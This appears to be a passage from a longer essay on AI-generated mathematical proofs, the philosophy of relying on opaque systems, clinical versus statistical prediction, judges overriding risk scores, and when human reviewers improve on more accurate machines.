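In most fields, people who don't understand an answer also can't be sure it is right, so it is hard to separate a lack of understanding from a risk of error. Mathematics makes the two easier to separate. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took computing equivalent to around three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. People chose the problems and organised the results, and the model did the mathematics.

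Many of the results come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The theorem and every step of its proof are written in Lean, and a program checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. If it finds no gap, the theorem holds exactly as written. A person still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind.

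About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The title's count of 719 excludes three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew on 7 October, after someone found a sign error in a proof. OpenAI revised another fourteen. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) notes that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs, so a reader has more reason to trust the formalised results.

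A checked proof can establish a result without explaining it. For example, if two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, the other 62 squares cannot be covered with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. A computer could establish this with certainty by trying every arrangement, but we would still not know why the task is impossible.

Dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing because each domino covers one black square and one white one, and opposite corners have the same colour. If both missing corners are white, 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain, so at least two black squares will always stay uncovered. Someone who understands this can see that the obstacle disappears if one black and one white corner are missing instead, and in that case the dominoes do fit. She can also say at once that dominoes won't cover a 100 by 100 board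 with opposite corners missing, where checking every arrangement would be hopeless.

Lean would accept either proof. Its acceptance means that the theorem is true, whether or not the proof contains an idea that a person could learn and use elsewhere.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he had signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They explain that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook.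 An AI can now produce a solution without anybody gaining the insight. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compared this to airdropping someone on the summit of Everest instead of letting them climb, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. OpenAI's 166-page paper on Navier–Stokes contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide.

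The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) made recommendations in response to this complaint. Its members are nine unpaid researchers, and it formed after OpenAI approached some of them about setting up an advisory board. AGMAI writes in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that, by long-standing custom, mathematicians who publish a paper understand its argument, have checked it themselves, and answer colleagues' questions about it. The group had to add a category for "papers that are not yet understood by anybody". For these, it asks AI companies to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, write up each proof in the normal style, and pay for the work of understanding it without directing that work.

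These requests show that mathematicians want to know things a certificate from Lean leaves open: which idea makes the proof work, whether the idea is new, and what other problems it might solve. Sometimes they can't understand the proof well enough to start answering these questions. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

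Bad writing can be fixed, and the gap in understanding may not last long. OpenAI has published summaries of how the model approached ten of the problems and promised clearer papers in future. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the company also plans to pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand the major results. A model that finds a proof by brute force today might find the equivalent of the colouring argument next year. But people still have to absorb the results, which they do slowly. OpenAI started training the model on 28 August, and on 21 September its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* already reported more than 100 solved problems. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) rejects the claim that the October release advanced mathematics at all and urges mathematicians to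 stop working with OpenAI.

Other mathematicians think the declaration overstates the importance of understanding. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and member of the advisory group, agrees that there is a crisis but refused to sign. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum, with mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand at one end and those who seek understanding in order to solve problems at the other. Gowers places himself in the second group and doesn't want to tell its members that they have the wrong temperament.

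Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested, and that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Understanding, he writes, is "in some sense, a luxury".

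One of OpenAI's results supports him up to a point. The Riemann hypothesis implies that a certain function, whose zeros are closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros to the right of a particular line. Mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a region that gets thinner higher up, and the new manuscript claims to rule them out in a strip of fixed width. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that if a human had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal". If the proof is right, anyone studying prime numbers can build on the result without having followed the argument.

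They can do so safely because a true theorem stays true. The strip will not stop working after a flood, as the flag on the hotel's address did. The argument that control requires understanding therefore has much less force in mathematics than in a benefits office. But mathematicians stand to lose the understanding itself, which many of them regard as the purpose of the subject, and the ideas it might have led to.

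### Can people rely on what they don't understand?

Few drivers could explain how an engine works, and few patients could check a doctor's diagnosis. Nguyen mentions satellite navigation, which lets anyone find their position without the skills navigators once needed, and hardly anyone regrets the change. Past fears that calculators and other new tools would weaken the mind typically proved unfounded, according to the Hindustan Times article on the declaration.

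In most of these cases, however, somebody does understand. The driver can take her car to a mechanic, and the patient can ask for a second opinion. They rely on other people's understanding and can call on it when something goes wrong. The commentator was worried about algorithms that nobody understands. A closer comparison is aspirin, which people took before scientists could explain how it worked. They were right to take it, because they had plenty of evidence that it was effective.

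In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek develop a general theory from this kind of evidence. They focus on computer simulations, which may involve far more steps than a person could follow in a lifetime. They argue that we can be justified in trusting a result even if we can't see how the computer reached it, as long as the process reliably gives correct results. They call this view "computational reliabilism". We can check a process's reliability by testing it against cases with known answers, looking at its past successes and failures, and asking experts whether its methods are sound.

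This is a good answer to anyone who says that we should never act on the output of an opaque system. Mathematicians reason in much the same way when they accept a long proof because Lean has checked it. But the commentator didn't say that algorithms were unreliable. An officer with excellent grounds for trusting a flag may still be unable to tell the claimant why he was flagged, so the system's reliability justifies her relying on it but doesn't improve her understanding.

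A record of reliability also applies only to conditions like those it came from. It needs an independent check of the answers, which DWP's figures for its own model don't fully provide.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan challenges the objection more directly. She argues that a model can help us understand the world even if we can't follow its workings. This depends on having independent evidence that connects the model to what we want to understand. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

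One of her examples is a model that classifies photographs of skin as showing melanoma or not. Doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so they can use the model to learn more about that relation without knowing what each part of the network does. A model meant to predict people's sexual orientation from their faces may be no more opaque, but scientists have no comparable evidence that the two are related, and the model may be picking up how people pose or groom themselves for photographs.

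Sullivan's point also applies to fraud. Suppose a model gives weight to shared bank accounts, and investigators have separately established, by tracing payments, that organised fraudsters use them. The department can then learn something true about fraud from the model, such as how common the practice is in different towns. Without the investigators, it would have only a correlation that might come from fraudsters, from hostels, or from both. So opacity alone doesn't rule out understanding, but the evidence that makes understanding possible comes from investigators, whom the department no longer seems to need.

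Understanding fraud is also different from understanding why a model flagged someone, and Sullivan is concerned with fraud. A claimant who asks why the model picked *him* wants an explanation of the flag, and for that it does matter how the model got from his details to his score.

### Would publishing the code help?

The commentator's remedy works well for rules that a programmer wrote. For example, the code might add 30 points when a claimant's bank account appears on another claim, and flag every score above 50. Anyone who can read the code can see why a claimant with 60 points was flagged, and that he would have scored 30 and avoided the flag if no other claim had listed his account.

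The code for a learned model instead starts with a set of numbers, called weights, and repeatedly uses them to guess which past claims were fraudulent, adjusting them a little whenever the guesses are wrong. Almost the same code could learn to recognise spam or cats, so someone who reads it can find out how the model was trained, but not what it learned about fraud.

The department could publish the weights too. A very simple model has one weight for each fact about the claimant, so a reader can see how much each fact counts. A neural network may have millions of weights, and the effect of any one fact depends on the others. A shared account might raise the score of a claimant who has just moved house and lower the score of one who hasn't, so a reader couldn't look up a single number for the effect of a shared account.

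Publishing the whole model would still be useful, because an outsider could change one detail of a claim, run it again, and see whether the flag disappeared. This would show what could have changed the outcome, which is part of understanding why the claim was flagged. It wouldn't show whether a shared account is a good reason for suspicion, or what to do about a hostel. To decide those things, a person needs knowledge of fraud and hostels that the code doesn't contain.

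The commentator's own comparison to the human genome supports the same conclusion. Scientists had sequenced nearly all of the genome by 2003, and anyone can download it, but biologists are still working out what much of it does.

Code can have effects that nobody expects even when it is easy to understand. The commentator's example of algorithms that behave badly out of sight was high-frequency trading, where many programs react to one another within fractions of a second. The two programs that drove up the price of *The Making of a Fly* on Amazon were far simpler. One seller set its price at 99.83 percent of the other's, and the other set its price at 127.059 percent of the first's. Together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round, so a book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. Each rule fits on one line, and someone who read only one of them would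 have found nothing wrong with it.

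## Human judgement or statistical rule: the case for each

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how a person will behave. In *clinical* prediction, an expert considers the facts of a case and forms a judgement. In *statistical* or *mechanical* prediction, a fixed formula combines the facts, so anyone who enters the same facts gets the same answer. The book began a dispute that has since spread to courts and benefits offices.

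People who favour human judgement make two claims that are easily confused. The first is that people will sometimes decide better than a formula because they can use information it leaves out. The second is that people should make some decisions even if a formula would be more accurate.

### The broken leg

Meehl thought that formulas usually did better than human judgement, but he also gave the best-known example of what they miss. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, subject and personality to predict a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who then learns that the professor has just broken his leg will ignore the formula.

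The researchers may have built the formula well and still had no broken legs among their past cases, because few people break a leg in any given week. The doctor has no data on film-going among the injured either, but he knows how a plaster cast restricts movement and what it takes to get into a cinema seat, and he can combine the two even if he has never done so before. The officer who recognised the hostel's bank account was using the same kind of knowledge.

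It is hard to know when to stop overriding the formula. Suppose it predicts that the professor will go to the cinema on each of 100 Fridays, and he goes on 90 of them. On two of the ten Fridays when he stays at home, he has a broken leg. A friend who overrides the formula only on those two Fridays is right 92 times.

Suppose the friend also overrides the formula on ten other Fridays because the professor looked tired at lunch. The professor stays at home on two of these and goes out on eight. The friend has gained two correct predictions and lost eight, which leaves 86 correct, fewer than the formula would have got right alone.

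The friend was right that tiredness matters. The professor stayed at home on two of the ten Fridays when he looked tired, compared with about one in twelve of all the Fridays when his leg was sound. But even when he looked tired, he was more likely to go out than stay at home. A broken leg justifies overriding the rule because it makes staying at home almost certain. Most of what an expert notices about a case is weaker evidence, like the tired look. So the example supports human judgement only if experts can tell the two kinds of evidence apart, and Meehl doubted that they often could.

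### Theories about cases without precedent

The broken leg is an exception to a rule that works well. In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg are more interested in cases where the existing data as a whole are misleading. They argue that AI predicts from past data, while people can form a theory of what causes what, act on it, and so produce new data. They call a gap between what someone believes and what the data so far support a "data-belief asymmetry".

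Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. By 1900, attempts at powered flight had produced only failures and a few deaths, and a forecaster who relied on that record would have predicted more of the same. The Wright brothers had ideas about what a wing had to do, and in 1901 they built a wind tunnel to test small model wings. They flew in 1903. Much of the evidence that they could fly would not have existed if they had waited for it before acting.

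Felin and Holweg describe AI as largely backward-looking and imitative. They note that developers had trained the language models of early 2024 on about 13 trillion tokens (roughly words), while a child hears some 36.5 million words in its first five years. This is good evidence that people and language models learn differently, but it doesn't show that a model can't produce anything new. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of October 2026 make that claim hard to believe. Machines can also run experiments, as King's robot scientist did in the 2000s when it tested its own hypotheses about yeast. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) still list genuinely novel problems among the things people do better, but they add that the human advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next.

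The argument is stronger against the kind of system a benefits office uses. A fraud model scores claims by their resemblance to earlier ones. It doesn't generate a hypothesis about a flooded street and send someone to check.

But we can tolerate fewer mistakes from a benefits officer than from an inventor. Dozens of people had wrong theories of flight, and that hardly mattered once the Wright brothers had one that worked. If an officer forms a new theory about every claimant, her successes don't make up for her failures, because each failure leaves somebody without money or pays a fraudster.

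### The record of the formulas

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, took the opposite view. Felin and Holweg quote his advice from 2018: "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." The evidence for this goes back to Meehl, who found about twenty studies comparing experts with formulas on the same cases. The formulas generally did at least as well.

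Many more studies followed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled those on human health and behaviour. Formulas were on average about 10 percent more accurate than experts, and did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a later preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the number of studies at 136 and wrote that no more than 5 percent favoured the clinician.

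The formula's advantage is modest. In more than half of the studies, it did not substantially outperform the experts. But the experts rarely outperformed the formula, which is striking given that they had years of training and the formulas were often little more than weighted sums. Equal performance also favours the formula in practice, because it costs almost nothing to run.

These studies compared ways of *combining* information, and people often did the collecting. Some of the data that researchers fed into the formulas were clinicians' own impressions of their patients. A benefits office could conclude from the studies that the officer should perhaps enter what she learns about the hostel in a form for a formula to use, instead of weighing it in her head, but not that she should stop phoning claimants.

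### Noise

Experts do worse than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. A bathroom scale is biased if it always reads two kilos too high, and noisy if it gives a different weight each time you step on it. A formula may be biased, but it gives two people with identical files the same score.

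In American courts, for example, federal sentencing guidelines from the 1980s set a range of months for each combination of offence and criminal record, and judges generally had to stay within it. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reports that differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply and almost doubled in some jurisdictions. According to one study he cites, a defendant could receive six more months in prison just because a harsh judge heard the case. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew.

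Some of this variation may reflect disagreement between judges rather than noise. Two judges who disagree about whether prison should punish or rehabilitate will pass different sentences for the same crime, though each may be consistent. Huq acknowledges that a disparity alone doesn't prove anything is wrong, but he thinks the racial figures are hard to excuse.

Consistency can also make a mistake worse. If a fraud model treats every hostel as a criminal gang, it will do so in every town, whereas a few officers out of a hundred would probably recognise an honest hostel. But the department can fix the problem everywhere by correcting the model once, while it would have to retrain the officers one by one.

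### Judges who override a risk score

None of this settles Bishop's claim about people who work *with* an AI, because the experts in these studies worked without the formulas, whereas bail judges often have a formula to help them.

A bail judge in the United States decides whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) credit the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues with showing that an algorithm can substantially outperform a bail judge working alone. The 2023 paper examines what happens when the judge sees an algorithm's recommendation and can override it.

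The NBER paper *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic region, using data from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest and number of previous convictions, then converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm is closer to Meehl's formulas than to modern AI, but it predicts about as well as the machine-learning method that Kleinberg's team developed. The judge receives the scores, a recommendation, and a report with details that the algorithm ignores, including a full description of the charges.

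Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, because a simple count of misconduct among released defendants would be unfair to lenient judges, who choose to release more risky people. Suppose a judge releases 100 of 130 defendants, and 18 of the 100 miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 100 defendants with the lowest scores and only 15 had missed court or been arrested again, the judge's discretion would have raised the misconduct rate by three percentage points. A judge who released more people than other judges, but ranked defendants as the algorithm did, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

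The judge had detained some of the 100 defendants with the lowest scores, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the city having assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges had released most of the defendants with a given score, and the researchers extrapolated from those judges' results to what would have happened if everyone with that score had gone free. The conclusions depend heavily on this extrapolation. When the researchers instead assumed the best and the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 percent.

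With the extrapolation, it came to 90 percent. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than chance at choosing whom to override. The result held when the researchers used other methods of extrapolation and when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. The 2025 journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same split between the judges.

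This is a counterexample to the claim that a human with an AI will always beat the AI alone. But the other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

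The weaker judges also reacted to things that had nothing to do with the case in front of them. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low scores, as if the same exception applied to them. Misconduct didn't fall.

Other studies of criminal justice mostly agree. Huq cites research on probation officers whose overrides made a risk tool less accurate. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) is more favourable to human judgement. It reports that reoffending fell when officers chose closer supervision for people on parole than the algorithm recommended. The officers may have spotted dangers that the algorithm missed, or closer supervision may reduce reoffending by almost anyone, in which case the officers didn't need any special insight.

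### The case that doesn't depend on accuracy

Even if every judge had done worse than the algorithm, many people would still want a judge to decide who goes to jail. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the common argument that human decisions are so bad that machines must be an improvement. They write that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

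One argument for human judgement is that someone should be answerable for a decision. If an officer wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant can demand that she explain herself, apologise and put it right, and her employer can discipline her. When a learned model makes the same mistake, the programmer can say that she never wrote the rule that caused the refusal, and the manager can say that he couldn't have foreseen it. The model itself can't apologise or be disciplined. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Greater accuracy doesn't close the gap, because even if a system is right 999 times in 1,000, the remaining claimant is still owed an answer.

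A person may also be owed reasons and a hearing. Huq recounts how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious official looked into it. Taylor needed someone to listen because she knew things about her case that weren't in the database. She might also reasonably have minded a refusal less if the person deciding had heard her out. On this view, a hearing treats her as a citizen with something to say, whether or not it reduces errors.

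The strongest version of the moral case is about the nature of the decision-maker. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that we should not ask computers to do certain things even if they can do them. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), separates "reckoning", the calculation at which computers excel, from "judgment", which requires caring about the world one is thinking about. A sentencing formula can include a number for dependent children, but a judge who sends a mother to prison knows what it is for a child to lose her. On this view, nobody who lacks that knowledge should pass sentence.

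This resembles Bishop's humanity gap, but Weizenbaum and Smith need to claim only that some decisions call for a person who understands how serious they are, even if she performs no better than the machine.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined possible justifications for such a right and found none of them adequate.

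He answers the case of Catherine Taylor by imagining some Elizabeth Taylors, whom the system has *correctly* refused and who appeal anyway. The official has no easy way to tell the two groups apart, and whether someone appeals may depend more on money or education than on the merits of the claim. Benefits will go to some honest people but also to some dishonest ones, as happened in the office where the officer believed convincing fraudsters. If the problem is a bad database, he would rather the state repair it for everyone than pay officials to correct the cases of those who complain.

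Huq also doubts that human decisions show more respect. Someone who appears before an overworked official may have her failings discussed in front of a stranger who dislikes her, and she might prefer an impersonal machine. Officials don't always give reasons either. Courts refuse appeals without explanation, and a defendant may find the criminal justice system as baffling as any algorithm. He thinks an algorithm does have reasons behind it, because its designers chose what it should predict and which data to use.

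That last reply doesn't give Taylor what she wants, because the designers' reasons explain why there is a background check, and she is asking why it flagged *her*. The reply about Elizabeth Taylors is better, but it counts errors across the whole population. Huq says the pertinent question is whether Taylor faced a flawed system, and that a mistake in her case doesn't by itself establish a wrong. Someone who believes the state owes each person a hearing has already rejected that way of counting. In a footnote, Huq considers a version of this objection, that the state's moral legitimacy depends on people taking part in decisions about them. He doesn't find it compelling, but says he isn't sure he has a complete response.

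People's wish for a human decision may also be a matter of habit. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public could in time come to demand decisions *by* AI instead. But if people stop asking for hearings, that won't show that the state never owed them any.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A fraud score is calibrated if, of the claims it rates as 80 percent likely to be fraudulent, about 80 percent are. This right would also cover fair procedure, privacy and equal treatment.

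### Where the two sides part

In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was good at finding defective water pipes. Huq recounts that the city went back to human decisions and found far fewer bad pipes. The city should have chosen the more accurate method, because the decisions were about pipes rather than people, so no one was owed a hearing, and residents needed the city to dig in the right places.

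Bail is less simple than the pipes, but the law in the city that Angelova's team studied makes the two cases more alike. Judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. They aren't supposed to assess guilt or punish anyone. So a judge who predicts that risk less accurately than the algorithm is doing the job worse, at least if new arrests are a fair measure of new crimes.

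Sentencing is different because judges may pursue several aims at once. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that when judges received predictions of future offending, defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much a sentence should reflect what someone might do next rather than what they have done, which data on reoffending cannot settle. Even Huq says that machines should not make decisions that involve morally charged judgements, so he and the defenders of human judgement partly disagree about which decisions those are.

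### What a signature adds

We can't conclude from the moral case that any particular arrangement provides what a human decision-maker should. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), Nevada planned to have an AI tool draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would review each draft. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

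An hour of speech makes a transcript of about 9,000 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through 1,250 of them in five minutes, even if they looked at no other evidence. A referee who had conducted the hearing herself might still spot a bad draft, but one who hadn't would be signing reasons she had no time to check. If the claimant later asked why he lost, she could only read those reasons back to him. The procedure also makes agreement easier than disagreement, because a referee who accepts the draft only has to sign it, while one who rejects it has to revise it and the department investigates the discrepancy.

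Some evidence suggests that a recommendation changes how responsible people feel, or at least how much blame they expect. Albright, an economist, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. The results are consistent with judges having less to fear from a mistake when they could point to the algorithm. This may have helped defendants whom nervous judges would otherwise have kept in jail. But judges who can share the blame with an algorithm are less accountable for their decisions, which weakens one of the reasons for having a judge decide.

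Some lawyers who take the moral case seriously have therefore stopped relying on the person in the loop. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes a right to challenge an AI's decision, modelled on due process. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) goes further, concluding that the existing European right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity. Adam-Prassl wants the law to protect human agency by other means as well. A claimant can have a real hearing after an automated refusal if the official hearing the case has the time to investigate and the power to reverse the decision.

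## When a person can improve on a more accurate machine

Suppose an official has the time to investigate a machine's decisions and the power to reverse them. Whether her reversals make the decisions more accurate depends on three numbers: the machine's accuracy (*a*), the share of its errors that she corrects (*c*), and the share of its correct answers that she makes wrong (*s*).

The machine alone is right in a share *a* of cases and wrong in the remaining 1 − *a*. Her corrections add (1 − *a*)*c*, and her mistakes take away *as*. So:

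team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

She improves on the machine only if she adds more than she takes away, which means that (1 − *a*)*c* must be greater than *as*. Rearranging gives:

*c*/*s* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct answers the machine gives for every wrong one. If it gives nine, she has to be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one.

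### The benefits officer and 1,000 claims

Suppose the benefits officer reviews 1,000 claims, corrects 30 percent of the machine's errors and wrongly changes 5 percent of its correct answers. If the machine is 70 percent accurate, it makes 300 errors, and she corrects 90 of them. She also wrongly changes 35 of its 700 correct answers. The office gets 755 claims right, so her review raises accuracy from 70 to 75.5 percent.

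Now the department buys a machine that is 90 percent accurate, and she works as before. The machine makes only 100 errors, and she corrects 30 of them, but she also spoils 45 of its 900 correct answers. Accuracy falls from 90 to 88.5 percent.

Her ratio of *c* to *s* is 6 in both offices. The ratio she needs rises steeply as the machine gets better:

| Machine's accuracy | Ratio she needs to exceed | Accuracy with this officer |
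|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 75.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 82.0% |
| 90% | 9 | 88.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 91.8% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.4% |

With the 99 percent machine, she would correct three errors in 1,000 claims, so she would improve on it only if she wrongly changed at most two of its 990 correct answers.

The formula only tallies outcomes, so it holds for any reviewer. The table also depends on the officer's habits staying the same when the machine improves. She might learn to trust the better machine, which would reduce both her mistakes and her corrections. The remaining errors might also be harder to spot.

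Real reviewers can correct most of a machine's errors and still lower overall accuracy. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves an equivalent condition for people working with a more accurate AI and examines seven clinical studies. In one, 12 radiologists read knee scans, saw a simulated AI's answer, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right in 1,242 readings and wrong in 306. The radiologists corrected 66 percent of its errors but changed 20 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones. The ratio of these two rates was 3.3, below the 4.1 needed to match the AI, so their final answers were 77 percent accurate, compared with the AI's 80 percent.

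In another of the studies, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with help from an AI. They corrected 42 percent of the AI's errors and changed only 5.5 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones. The ratio of those rates was 7.6, above the 2.7 needed to improve on the AI's accuracy. Together they reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 73 percent for the AI alone and 77 percent for the endoscopists alone, which counts as synergy.

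Campagner and colleagues blame the failures on a "dominance trap", in which a much better AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee readings don't fit this explanation very well, because radiologists who disagreed with the AI usually kept their first answer instead of deferring. They did so 202 times out of 223 when they were right and the AI was wrong, and nearly as often, 238 times out of 284, when they were wrong and the AI was right.

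### When Bishop's "always" is safe

Bishop's claim that the pair will "always" beat the AI alone is nearly true if the human is an ideal partner, who overrides the machine only when it is wrong and she is right. She never spoils a correct answer, so *s* is zero and the team's accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*c*, which can't be lower than *a*. The pair beats the machine if she corrects even one error, and ties with it if she corrects none.

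A person can improve on a more accurate machine if she overrides it only when, given everything she knows, it is more likely to be wrong than right. She will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but on average she will correct more errors than she introduces.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that extra information can't hurt someone who makes the best possible use of it, because she can always ignore it. But real people may misinterpret it, so *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats the perfectly rational decision-maker as an upper limit on how well real people could do with the same information.

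Ideal deference requires the officer to know when she is right, which is hard. Suppose she would decide 80 percent of 1,000 claims correctly on her own, the machine decides 90 percent correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. She would be right and the machine wrong on 80 claims, and the reverse would be true on 180. So she is right on 80 percent of all claims but only 31 percent of those where they disagree, which are the only ones where her opinion can change the outcome.

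To help, she has to pick out claims among those 260 where she is probably right. If her mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, she should override it only when she is more than 90 percent sure of her own answer. Her confidence also has to match how often she is right.

Even that may not be enough. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) assume that both partners are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. They consider every fixed rule for turning the partners' two probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident. They prove that any such rule will sometimes do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it essentially always follows the same partner.

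A partner who is calibrated overall may not be calibrated on the cases where the other disagrees. Suppose an officer reviewing 200 claims is 95 percent sure that each is honest, and 190 of them are. If the machine flags only the ten fraudulent claims, she is wrong every time they disagree, even though her confidence was right for the 200 claims as a whole. If it instead flags ten of the honest claims, she is right every time. She can't tell from her confidence alone which of these situations she is in.

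The theorem has an exception for certainty. A calibrated officer who is completely certain is never wrong, so she can safely override the machine. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one partner make the decisions and the other override only obvious mistakes. Meehl's friend worked roughly this way, overriding the formula only for broken legs.

The office can also record who turned out to be right when the officer and the machine disagreed, and for which kinds of claim. This record is information beyond what the theorem assumes, as is anything else the officer can learn about a particular case. The theorem shows only that well-calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee useful overrides, not that they are impossible.

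### Shared mistakes

The officer can do little good if she and the machine make the same mistakes. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, which is 0 if the two sets of mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

In the example above, the correlation was 0, and the officer alone would have correctly decided 80 of the 100 cases the machine got wrong. If someone always chose correctly between their two answers, accuracy would reach 98 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, she would correctly decide only 20 of those 100 cases, and perfect choices would bring accuracy to only 92 percent. The choices would also be harder, because the machine would be right in 120 of their 140 disagreements.

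Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to establish how much two partners' judgments can overlap before combining them stops helping. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which each partner gives an answer and a level of confidence, and a rule combines them. They assume that the evidence behind each partner's confidence follows a bell curve, and they exclude conversations in which the partners work out a new answer together. They claim that some rule can beat the better partner if, and only if, the correlation between the partners is below a threshold. The threshold is about 0.5 for two equally accurate partners who do little better than tossing a coin.

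They also claim that the possible gain depends on each partner's "metacognitive sensitivity", which is how well the partner's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. According to their bounds, the gain grows with the square root of the difference between the partners' sensitivities, so a difference four times as large would only double the gain.

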